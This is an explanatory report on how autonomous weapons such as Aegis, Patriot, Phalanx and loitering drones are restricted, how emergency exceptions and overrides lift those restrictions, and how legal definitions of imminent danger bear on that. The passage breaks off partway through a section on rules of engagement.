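# Restrictions and Emergency Exceptions in the Control of Autonomous Weapons

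## Operating modes, restrictions and exceptions in autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Examples include guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship and drones that circle until they detect an enemy radar. Some of these weapons are decades old. Armed forces limit when these weapons may fire on their own, either by confining them to certain targets, areas, periods or circumstances, or by requiring a person to approve each shot. They lift some of these limits in an emergency, mostly because an incoming missile can arrive before a person has identified it. However, a person or a system must first recognise the emergency, often from a few seconds of radar data, and can be wrong.

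### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition. The United States has precise definitions, set out in a directive that the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), describes an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, either individually or as part of a specific group, and engaging it means using force against it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 text said "human operator" and that the new text drops the word "human", but the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

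A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile to its target. A "fire and forget" missile, which needs no guidance from the shooter after launch, counts as semi-autonomous if a person picked its target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile sent into an area to hit any tanks of a given model it finds there is therefore autonomous, even though a person launched it with a clear purpose.

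An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator watches and can stop. Its design must let the operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has malfunctioned. Many writers say a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of an unsupervised autonomous one. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, suggests dropping the loop language in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He thinks it implies a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack.

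The classes overlap, which causes much confusion. In the directive, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service treats the two as separate classes and uses "lethal autonomous weapon" only for the unsupervised kind. That is probably why its primer lists none known to be in the American inventory, while Horowitz counts a naval gun in service since 1980 as an existing autonomous weapon. Both positions are defensible under the definitions they use.

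None of this depends on how advanced the machine is. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (Gregory Allen, CSIS, 2022) gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that has existed for decades. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over a region for up to nine hours, compares the radar emissions it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, and attacks the source of a match. It can do this with traditional software, without machine learning.

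### One system in several modes

The words "in its autonomous mode" matter because a single weapon can have several modes. An operating mode is a setting that fixes which steps of an engagement the machine takes alone and which need a person. Before a ship's missile launcher fires, for example, a person or a machine has to detect an object, track it, identify it and select it as a target. In a semi-automatic mode, the computer carries out these steps and recommends a shot, which a person must approve, so the launcher is a semi-autonomous weapon. If the crew switches it to automatic and the same person watches and can intervene, it is an operator-supervised weapon. If that person leaves the console, it becomes an unsupervised autonomous weapon, although its design has not changed.

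American policy requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons, including those with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, though some classes are exempt. The requirement appears in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an archived plain-text copy of the directive. A developer cannot avoid the review simply by promising that crews will normally leave the weapon in its semi-autonomous setting.

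### Restrictions, exceptions and overrides

A rule that governs a weapon in an emergency has three parts. A context restriction is a condition on target, place, time or situation that must hold before the weapon may fire. An emergency exception lifts that restriction when a stated danger is present. An override is the act of invoking the exception on a particular occasion.

On a warship in a tense but peaceful strait, for example, a restriction might require an officer to approve the target before any missile is launched, with an exception when a fast, low object is heading for the ship. The officer might override the restriction by switching the launcher to automatic, or a computer might override it after finding that the conditions of the exception are met.

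Both arrangements exist. Horowitz describes the first in the Phalanx naval gun, which a person normally controls directly, but which the operator can switch to an automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person can track and engage. The second appears in the Ship Self-Defense System, which links a US Navy ship's sensors to its short-range weapons. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) explains that the ship's officers assign rules to sectors around the ship ahead of time, and the computer then orders an engagement against any track (its running record of one detected object) that meets every condition in the rule. The officers still make a decision, but they make it earlier, perhaps hours earlier, and about a type of situation, without knowing which particular object will later appear on the screen.

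An exception can lift some restrictions and leave others in place. In the 2012 version of its directive, the Department of Defense allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, but still barred them from selecting humans as targets. The directive also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform be designed so that, if it lost communications, it would not select any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. A different rule could instead treat lost communications as an exception and allow the weapon to act alone.

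People use the word "override" for two opposite actions. In the 2023 directive, operators "override" a supervised weapon by intervening against what it is doing. This is a stop command, which halts or forbids firing that the system would otherwise carry out. Turning the Phalanx to automatic is a permissive override, which lifts a restriction and so allows firing that would otherwise not happen. If a stop command comes too late, the weapon has already fired, perhaps at the wrong target, whereas a late permissive override means it has not fired, perhaps when a real missile was approaching. A weapon can offer its operator both controls, and good access to one does not make up for poor access to the other.

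### Rules of engagement and identification

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when and how a force may use its weapons. Commanders can make them tighter than the law of war requires, often for political reasons, and the American directive obliges anyone who uses an autonomous weapon to follow them. Tight rules slow a force's response. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) recounts a fictional night action, paraphrased from a Navy planning document, in which three amphibious ships lie off a coast where a rebellion has been simmering. The rules are highly restrictive to avoid sparking hostilities, and they drastically shrink the space in which the ships can defend themselves.

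A crew also needs to identify a target before it fires. In electronic identification of friend or foe, a ship or aircraft transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft automatically answers with the correct code. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since an airliner does not carry military codes and a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder.

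Crews and computers therefore combine the friend-or-foe reply with other evidence. Prengaman and colleagues give one sample rule for the Ship Self-Defense System that covers a short-range missile and a gun. For both weapons, the object must be in the air, tracked by radar and moving at 500 knots or more, but its identity may still be "unknown". The rule also requires one invalid response to a military friend-or-foe challenge for the missile, but not for the gun, which is for the last moments of an attack.

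In Whitely's story, an aircraft leaves the commercial traffic pattern, and its label changes from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile". It becomes "positive hostile" only when the sensors detect missiles separating from it. The officers first engage in semi-automatic mode, then let the system make the last kills in full automatic. The document was written to explain the system's merits, so it is unsurprising that the story ends well for the ships, but the sequence fairly illustrates how restrictions loosen as evidence accumulates and time runs out.

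### How much time there is

Why not simply keep a person's approval in every case? The answer for ships is mostly geometry. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. With the height of the radar and the height of the missile in metres, the distance in kilometres at which the missile first comes into view is roughly

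d ≈ 4.12 × (√h_radar + √h_missile)

The constant in the radar horizon formula follows from the size of the earth. The horizon is about √(2Rh) away from a point at height h above a sphere of radius R. Radar engineers set R to four-thirds of the earth's true radius because the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards. *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a page from a US Navy handbook, gives the same formula with a constant of 1.23 for nautical miles and feet.

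If the radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile is at 5 metres, the missile comes over the radar's horizon at a distance of about 28 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one at 900 metres per second covers it in 31 seconds. These speeds are reasonable assumptions because the training text *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)* lists anti-ship missiles at Mach 0.9, which is about 300 metres per second at sea level, and at Mach 2 and above.

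The crew has only part of that time to decide. A rotating radar may need several seconds between looks at an object, and it needs more than one look to establish a reliable track. The interceptor then needs time to fly out. Prengaman and colleagues put a typical manual decision at 15 seconds. Suppose that tracking takes another 6 seconds, which is our guess for illustration. After those 21 seconds, the slower missile is still 21 km away, with more than a minute left to run. The faster one is under 9 km away and will hit in about 10 seconds. An interceptor flying at the same speed would meet it a little over 4 km from the ship, leaving almost no time to see whether the shot had worked and fire another.

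That second shot greatly improves the ship's chance of stopping a missile. If each shot has a probability p of success and the shots are independent, the chance that at least one of n shots succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.8, one shot gives 80%, two give 96% and three give just over 99%. Against two missiles at once, the ship has to stop both, so the chances with one, two or three shots at each fall to 64%, 92% and 98%. A slow decision can therefore leave the ship time to fire but remove most of its safety margin.

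Prengaman and colleagues consider a harsher case, with a horizon of about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and a missile travelling half a nautical mile per second. The missile would hit 20 seconds after crossing the horizon, and a 15-second decision would use three-quarters of that time. They conclude that a process with a person in the loop cannot work in this case.

Their conclusion holds for that geometry and should not be applied much beyond it. Doubling the height of the radar in our example to 40 metres adds only 8 or 9 seconds of warning against the fast missile. But a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile at about 235 km, more than four minutes out, if it had enough power and could distinguish the missile from the waves. A ship with that much warning has much less need for an exception that removes human approval. A ship on its own, or one facing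 many missiles at once, may have no other way to defend itself.

### False engagements and missed threats

If an exception takes effect when it should not, the result is a false engagement, in which the weapon fires at something that is not a threat. Prengaman and colleagues trace these errors to two kinds of radar track. Some tracks correspond to no real object, because the radar has picked up clutter from the surroundings or the effects of jamming. Others belong to real objects that pose no danger, such as the navy's own aircraft or an ally's. The American directive's related term, "unintended engagement", is broader because it also includes unacceptable collateral damage.

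The opposite error is a missed threat, in which the weapon fails to fire at a real attack in time. The emergency exception may never take effect, or it may take effect too late for an interceptor to stop the attack.

With the same sensors and the same amount of time, reducing one error usually increases the other. A rule that requires more evidence before firing will spare more innocent aircraft but let more missiles through. Better sensors or earlier warning can reduce both errors, but a crew cannot acquire those in the middle of an attack. Never firing does not solve the problem either. The Department of Defense explicitly says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, and that it does not mean never engaging targets.

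False alarms can also lead to late responses to real threats. Prengaman and colleagues warn that when a system reacts to tracks that are not real, commanders immediately lose confidence in it and may stop using its automatic modes. If they do, the crew must approve every shot by hand, even against missiles that leave no time for it.

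## How restrictions and overrides are built into a weapon

A restriction on a weapon can be a line of software, a key-operated switch or an order read out at the start of a watch. An override affects only some of these, so judging whether an emergency exception is safe requires knowing which restrictions a weapon has and which of them a crew under attack can lift.

### The kinds of limit

The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, is the Geneva body that works to uphold the law of war. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit all others in the following ways:

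- the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
- the duration of use
- the area the weapon may cover
- the scale of use, which could mean a cap on the number of shots
- the situation of use, for example only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- human supervision, with a person able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time

These limits matter because the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not pick each target. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a position paper of October 2025, explains that the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalized "target profile". The user may not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. Suppose the profile is "airborne, approaching and faster than 500 knots". Many anti-ship missiles fit it, but so does an airliner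 with a strong tailwind. An area limit that excludes everything above 1,000 metres would spare the cruising airliner without any change to the profile.

The ICRC used to list the absence of civilians as an example of a limit on situations. Its March 2026 restatement makes this the limit itself, so states would have to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects (ICRC, 2026). A strict reading would rule out automatic missile defence on a warship in a busy strait, with tankers nearby and airliners overhead, although this is one of the places where a navy most wants it. Navies instead rely on limits on target and area there.

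Since 2023, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has required a weapon to complete its engagements within a geographic area and timeframe consistent with its commander's intent. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request further input from the operator. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Human Rights Watch, which criticized much of the new text, welcomed this addition.

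### The firing condition

One can write these limits, together with the controls described in the previous section, as a single condition:

FIRE = (T ∧ A ∧ D ∧ N ∧ S ∧ V) ∧ ¬STOP ∧ (P ∨ E)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". T, A, D, N, S and V stand for the limits on target, area, duration, number of shots, situation and supervision, and each is true when its limit holds. STOP is true while a stop command is active, P if a person has approved the shot, and E if an emergency exception is open. Real systems spread this logic over many programs, switches and orders, but the formula shows what each control can do.

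In a semi-autonomous mode, E is always false, so the weapon cannot fire without P. Switching to automatic makes E true. The exception replaces only a person's approval, so the weapon still cannot fire at a missile outside the permitted area. If commanders also want to lift the area limit in an emergency, the designer has to replace A with (A ∨ E_A), where E_A is a separate exception with its own conditions. Commanders can easily say that a crew may "override the restrictions" in an emergency without having decided which restrictions they mean.

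The stop command sits outside the brackets. It blocks a shot even if a person has approved it and an exception is open.

The computer must evaluate these terms using only sensor readings and settings, and some readings are missing or wrong. A cautious designer treats a condition as unmet when its status is unknown, but this approach can block valid shots. If each of the six readings independently comes out right 99% of the time against a real missile, all six come out right only about 94% of the time, so the restrictions would block roughly one valid shot in seventeen. Supervision is the hardest term to measure, because software can check that someone has logged in at the console but cannot easily check that the person understands what is on the screen.

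Designers can build a stop command in two ways. The weapon can continue until it receives a stop signal, or it can continue only as long as it keeps receiving permission. Both designs behave the same way while communications work, but if the link fails, the first keeps attacking and the second stops.

### Weapons control orders

Air defence units work under standing orders that set how certain they must be of a target's identity before firing. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. "Weapons tight" allows it to fire at targets it has positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" allows it to fire at anything it has not identified as friendly.

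| Order | Friendly | Unknown | Hostile | Attacking the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No | Only on a formal order | Only on a formal order | Yes |
| Tight | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Free | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tight and free differ mainly in how they treat unknown aircraft. An airliner with no military transponder is safe under tight unless somebody mistakes it for an enemy, but under free it is safe only if somebody establishes that it is harmless. These orders change which targets the firing condition permits. A commander can set them separately for different classes of target, such as free for ballistic missiles and tight for aircraft. Subordinates can normally make the order stricter for their own unit but cannot loosen it.

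Even "weapons hold", the strictest order, has an emergency exception that lets a unit defend itself. "Hold fire" sounds similar, but in American air defence it is an emergency order to stop shooting and, if technically possible, to prevent missiles already in flight from reaching their target. Under "cease fire", a milder order, the unit stops shooting at the target but continues to track it and lets missiles in flight carry on. An officer who has just recognised a friendly aircraft needs "hold fire", and may have only seconds to choose it.

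### Aegis

Automation in air defence began with finding targets and only later extended to the decision to fire. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces it to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic attack. In the late 1950s, the American SAGE network combined reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each one, but the operators still ordered every engagement.

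Aegis guides the air defence of American destroyers and cruisers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a total weapon system "from detection to kill", built around a radar that can track more than 100 targets. The crew controls it largely through doctrine statements, which are preset rules like those of the Ship Self-Defense System. A statement might cover tracks inside a given range, below a given height, above a given speed and closing on the ship.

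In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original directive, describes four modes of the Navy's Aegis system, based on a visit to its training centre. In manual mode, a person engages each radar track directly. In semi-automatic mode, the computer does part of the work, but a person still decides to fire. A third mode, Auto SM, automates more of the process for the ship's Standard Missiles but still requires a person to act before launch. Only the fourth mode, Auto-Special, removes that step. Once the crew has activated it, the computer compares each track with the active doctrine, assigns a missile to any that match, launches it and guides it to the target. An operator can stop the engagement. A key-operated fire inhibit switch breaks the firing circuit when set to safe, so that no software rule can launch a missile.

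P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) gives a different list of modes: semi-automatic, automatic special, automatic and "casualty", the last for a ship so badly damaged that the system must do what it can to save it. The software has changed many times and the Navy does not publish the details, so both accounts may be right about different versions. Scharre's is more useful here because it is more specific about where a person has to act. The word "automatic" in a mode's name does not show whether a person still has to approve the shot.

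The crew also needs to know where the automation is weak. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for the contents of technical manuals, requires a ship's combat system manual to explain how crews enter doctrine by hand to adjust the system's automated reactions. It must also describe what the system can and cannot do against each group of air threats, in automatic and semi-automatic modes and in clear and cluttered surroundings.

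On a ship facing a missile that arrives 20 seconds after it crosses the horizon, the meaningful human decisions are how narrowly to write the doctrine and when to activate it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that decisions at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the time of use, and that militaries may need to run autonomous systems at human speed. This is a sensible demand when there are minutes to spare, but not when there are only seconds.

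### Patriot

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. Before an attack, the crew enters the places it must defend, the areas where friendly aircraft will fly, the rules for identifying tracks and the current weapons control order. The crew also chooses between automatic and semi-automatic engagement.

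In either mode, the computer classifies each track from its speed, path and answers to friend-or-foe challenges, works out what it threatens and ranks it by urgency. In semi-automatic mode, the computer presents the target and waits for an operator to press the button. In automatic mode, it selects a launcher and fires unless an operator intervenes first. Crews have typically used automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft. This division is reasonable because a ballistic missile falls at a kilometre per second or more, which leaves little time for approval, and friendly aircraft should not look like ballistic missiles.

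The division works only if the computer classifies each track correctly, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An operator can order the battery to cease fire or hold fire, but must notice the mistake before the missile arrives. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent decades working on Patriot for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poorly suited to this kind of monitoring. They spend long periods with nothing to do, then have a few seconds to find an error in a system that is nearly always right.

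### Phalanx

Phalanx has a smaller task than Aegis or Patriot because it engages only objects that have come close to the ship. It has its own search and tracking radars, on the same mount as its 20 mm gun. The crew sets the minimum and maximum speeds of the objects Phalanx may engage, blocks it from firing in directions where its bullets would hit the ship, and chooses the mode.

In automatic mode, the gun searches until it detects an object, then checks whether the object is approaching, could still turn to hit the ship, and is moving at a speed within set limits. If the object meets all three conditions, the gun tracks it and opens fire. The radar follows both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer corrects the aim to bring them together. When the target breaks up, the gun stops firing and searches for another. In manual mode, it goes through the same steps up to recommending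 fire, but the operator has to press a button to fire.

The mount has no friend-or-foe equipment of its own, so a friendly aircraft that flies straight at the ship at the wrong speed can meet every condition for firing. The crew must therefore use automatic mode only when no friendly aircraft should be nearby, or be ready to use the hold-fire control. A current mount holds 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute, so it runs out after about 20 seconds of continuous fire. This limits both the damage a mistake can do and the number of missiles the gun can stop.

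On some ships, the Ship Self-Defense System directs Phalanx. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a page from a Navy training manual, that system's automatic mode can fire weapons, jam the missile's radar, launch decoys or combine these. Decoys and jamming are much less likely than a gun to kill the wrong people, so a cautious crew could apply the emergency exception to them first. An automatic mode protects the ship only once somebody has selected it, and the Phalanx on the USS *Stark* was on standby when two missiles hit the frigate in 1987.

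### When communications fail

A ship's crew can reach the stop control by hand, but a drone's operator may be 20 km from the aircraft and depend on a radio link. If that link was lost, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) barred the weapon from selecting new targets but let it finish an attack on one already selected.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits the sentence containing this rule but reaches a similar result less directly. A drone that starts choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it no longer qualifies for the semi-autonomous weapons' exemption from senior review. In effect, reviewers can now approve a design that the earlier rule prohibited. The wording on time, area and operator input still applies.

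The 2023 directive also made supervision more dependent on communications. As Scharre points out, the 2012 exemption for supervised weapons was based on the assumption that people would be beside the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new exemption covers networked defence, where the weapon and the people supervising it are in different places, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. If the communications link fails, nobody can send a stop command, and the weapon operates unsupervised unless it is designed to stop.

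Jamming makes restrictions and overrides harder to design because it lets the enemy choose when communications fail. If a weapon aborts whenever it loses its link, an enemy can stop it by jamming. If it instead starts searching for targets on its own, jamming can trigger that search, perhaps while the weapon is over a town or near friendly troops. The directive lists jamming among the causes of failure and requires weapons to work against adversaries who take countermeasures, so developers cannot treat jamming as a rare accident.

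Drone makers in Ukraine have adopted a compromise called terminal guidance. The pilot flies a small drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then follows that patch of the image and steers towards it for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest and the radio signal weakens as the drone descends behind trees and buildings. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that such autonomy raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are rough battlefield estimates, but even half that gain would explain the demand for terminal guidance. In July 2025, the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits.

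Terminal guidance fits the old rule. The glossary in AGORA's copy of the current directive classes it as semi-autonomous if the operator keeps control over the choice of target. This classification is harder to apply when smoke or a tree hides the target vehicle and the software has to find it again. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second can be anywhere within 30 metres of where it was last seen after two seconds, and anywhere within 150 metres after ten. A two-second search would therefore exclude a similar vehicle 50 metres away, but a ten-second search may lead the drone to it. The software would then, in practice, have selected a new target, although its designer meant it only to recover the original one. Limiting the search time, and having the drone abort if the time runs out, would keep it closer to the operator's decision.

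Another solution is to protect the link. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot can approve or abandon the attack until the last moment. The fibre adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag.

Policy may move towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised American targeting doctrine under which AI would start actions while people monitor them. The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Definitions will matter for drones that can operate both with and without human control. *The Pentagon's Autonomous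 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The systems described so far leave most legal judgement to the people who set them up. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed building some of it into the weapon. He set out his "ethical governor" in a 2007 report for the US Army and developed it with colleagues over the next two years. He took the name from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps it from running too fast.

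Arkin's governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the weapon that carries them out. It checks a proposed attack against two sets of constraints. Forbidding constraints come mainly from the law of war, for example a ban on attacking a hospital. Obligating constraints come mainly from the rules of engagement and the orders for the mission, for example an instruction to attack a certain kind of vehicle inside a certain area. The robot may fire only if it would violate no forbidding constraint and at least one obligating constraint requires the attack:

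PERMIT = ¬F₁ ∧ ¬F₂ ∧ … ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …)

Each F is true if the attack would break a particular prohibition, and each O is true if a particular instruction requires the attack. If no instruction is active, the bracket on the right is false and the robot does not fire, even at a lawful target. The robot must also identify the target with enough certainty before the governor checks the constraints. If an attack passes, the software compares the available weapons and aiming points, estimates the harm to civilians and property, and looks for a combination that achieves the military purpose with acceptable damage. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

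One of the team's simulated tests drew on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when American forces watched a large group of suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral and did not fire because their rules protected the cemetery. In the simulation, the governor also withheld permission to fire while the group was at the cemetery. This shows that the logic works when the robot already knows where the cemetery is and who the people are, but not whether a robot could find these things out.

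In Arkin's design, the operator can forbid an attack that the governor permits or order one that it blocks. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which constraints prevent it, and the operator must explicitly accept responsibility before overriding them. The robot records the decision for later review.

| Governor | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | No | No attack |
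| Refuses | Yes | Attack |
| Permits | No | Attack |
| Permits | Yes | No attack |

Logicians call this pattern an exclusive or. It lets the same control either stop or start an attack, which is dangerous when the situation is changing. Suppose the governor has permitted an attack and the operator, seeing a child near the target, overrides it. If the governor detects the child at the same moment and withdraws permission, the override reverses that refusal and the robot attacks. A separate stop command, as in the firing condition above, avoids this problem because it blocks the attack whether or not the governor permits it.

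Critics have mostly attacked the governor's inputs. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, has argued that robots lack sensors and software that can tell a civilian from a combatant, and that no one has a definition of "civilian" precise enough to program. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic doubted that a machine could weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because doing so takes judgement and depends on context. Arkin accepted that discrimination was an unsolved research problem. He replied that human soldiers also commit war crimes, sometimes out of fear or anger, and that a robot need only do better. He also argued that a robot has less reason to shoot first, since it does not need to protect itself while it waits for more evidence.

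Computer vision has improved greatly since then, but mostly at recognising objects. It can identify a rifle much better than it can tell whether the man carrying it is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer. The governor therefore looks most plausible for targets such as incoming missiles, which can usually be identified by how they move, and for fixed prohibitions such as a list of protected sites. Arkin's last point also weakens the case for emergency exceptions on uncrewed weapons, because an exception on an unaccompanied drone may protect only the drone, rather than several hundred sailors as on a destroyer.

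### The battleshort switch

Some military equipment has a battleshort, a switch that overrides safety interlocks rather than restrictions on targets or requirements for human approval. In a powerful radar or generator, these interlocks shut the equipment down when it overheats, loses oil pressure or has an open cabinet door that would let someone touch a live part. In combat, a shutdown may be worse than the damage it prevents, so the switch bypasses the interlocks to keep the equipment running. Its name comes from the way it short-circuits them.

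If a radar is about to overheat while missiles are approaching, the crew turns on battleshort, a switch that overrides the radar's automatic shutdown. The radar may burn out an hour later, but without it the ship might not survive that long. Battleshort keeps the weapon available but doesn't change the conditions for firing it, so the crew still needs approval or an open exception before it shoots.

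Battleshort is the simplest permissive override in this report. It is also easier to justify than the others because the people who take the risk are usually the people it protects, whereas an automatic mode can pass the risk to the people aboard an airliner. Even so, battleshort does not disable every safeguard. On many of the Army's field generators, it leaves the overspeed shutdown active because an engine that runs too fast can tear itself apart, which would harm the crew and cut the power anyway. The designers considered whether the emergency justified losing each interlock, and the limits on a weapon should be judged the same way.

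### Limits on the override

Somebody can misuse an override or forget to turn it off. One way armed forces and designers can limit this risk is to restrict who holds the override. On an American warship, the captain holds the authority to fire and can delegate it to the officer in charge of the combat information centre. A more senior officer has a wider view of the situation but takes longer to act. If the captain must run from the bridge to turn a key, the override may be useless against a fast missile. Delegating the authority in advance, for stated conditions, avoids much of this delay.

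Some weapons require two people to act together, as when two officers turn their keys to launch an American land-based nuclear missile. Suppose each person would approve an unjustified override 5% of the time and would approve a justified one in time 90% of the time. If they judge independently, requiring both approvals cuts unjustified overrides to 0.25%, but justified ones succeed only 81% of the time. Two officers who look at the same faulty display are far from independent, so the second person prevents fewer wrong overrides in practice. Requiring two people suits a nuclear weapon, which rarely has to fire within seconds, but is a poor choice for a gun that defends a ship at close range. In either case, one person should be able to issue a stop command, because requiring two would delay it.

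A weapon can require two actions to fire without requiring two people. The Pentagon's 2007 safety guide for unmanned systems called for at least two independent, validated messages in the proper order before a weapon fires, each from a separate deliberate action. One operator might send both. The requirement guards against a short circuit or a slip of the hand, but not against an operator who confidently makes the wrong decision.

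Time limits guard against the crew leaving the exception open after the emergency. Suppose a false track meets the firing rule on average once every 50 hours. If the crew uses automatic mode for 10 minutes, the chance of at least one false engagement is about 0.3%. Over a 12-hour watch, it is about 21%. The rate is invented, but at any constant rate the risk grows the longer the exception stays open, so leaving automatic mode promptly can matter as much as entering it carefully.

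The simplest way to ensure that an exception ends is a timer that returns the weapon to its restricted mode unless an operator renews the exception. However, the timer could run out in the middle of a raid, replacing the risk of a false engagement with the risk of a missed threat. A better design would warn the operator beforehand and, on expiry, block new engagements while letting the weapon finish those already under way. The exception could also end when no qualifying track has appeared for several minutes, though this suits a single attack better than a long one with pauses between waves.

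Whichever rule applies, the crew has to know which mode the weapon is in, because an operator who believes it is waiting for approval will not hurry to stop it. The 2023 directive requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, for example one that clearly shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It also requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

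Logging overrides helps a force learn whether its exceptions take effect at the right times and gives whoever invokes one a reason to be careful, but a log cannot itself stop a strike on the wrong target. The directive requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. A useful record of an override would include who invoked it and when, what the sensors showed at that moment, which limits it lifted and when the weapon returned to its restricted mode.

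If only overrides are recorded, though, officers may learn that hesitating is safer for their careers than acting. A Pentagon memorandum of September 2026, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, tries to correct a similar imbalance in how counter-drone systems are approved for service. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department issued a corrected copy in November. Under the memorandum, officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. It does not change the rules for operating these systems. A log of firing decisions could follow the same principle by recording when an officer considered an override and declined it, including cases where the supposed missile turned out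 to be an airliner.

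## What counts as imminent danger

The effect of a rule that lifts a restriction in "imminent danger" depends on how near the danger must be and who decides that it is near. Diplomats, soldiers and police officers work with different definitions. A weapon's software needs a condition it can calculate from sensor readings, and none of the legal definitions provides one.

### The Caroline formula

The best-known definition of imminent danger comes from a dispute over a steamboat. In 1837, the American steamer *Caroline* was carrying supplies to rebels who were fighting British rule in Canada from an island in the Niagara River. On the night of 29 December, a force from the Canadian side crossed the river, boarded the boat at its mooring in New York State, set it on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. Britain called the raid self-defence.

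Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied in April 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that the raiders had done nothing "unreasonable or excessive". *The Merits of the Case*, a book chapter on the dispute, discusses these phrases as tests of necessity, imminence and proportionality. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid passed them.

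Taken literally, the formula rules out almost any planned operation, since raiders who gather boats and choose a landing place have had time to deliberate. Many lawyers therefore accept that an attack can be imminent days before it arrives if the defender will have no later chance to stop it. The formula concerns one state's use of force against another and was never meant for a sailor deciding whether to shoot at a particular aircraft. But the idea of a last chance is useful to an engineer who has to write a trigger for a weapon.

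### Hostile act and hostile intent

American forces abroad use a looser test, set out in the Standing Rules of Engagement, which are baseline rules that commanders adapt for each mission. The rules date from 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) has released a partly redacted copy. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still describes them as the core reference for these forces.

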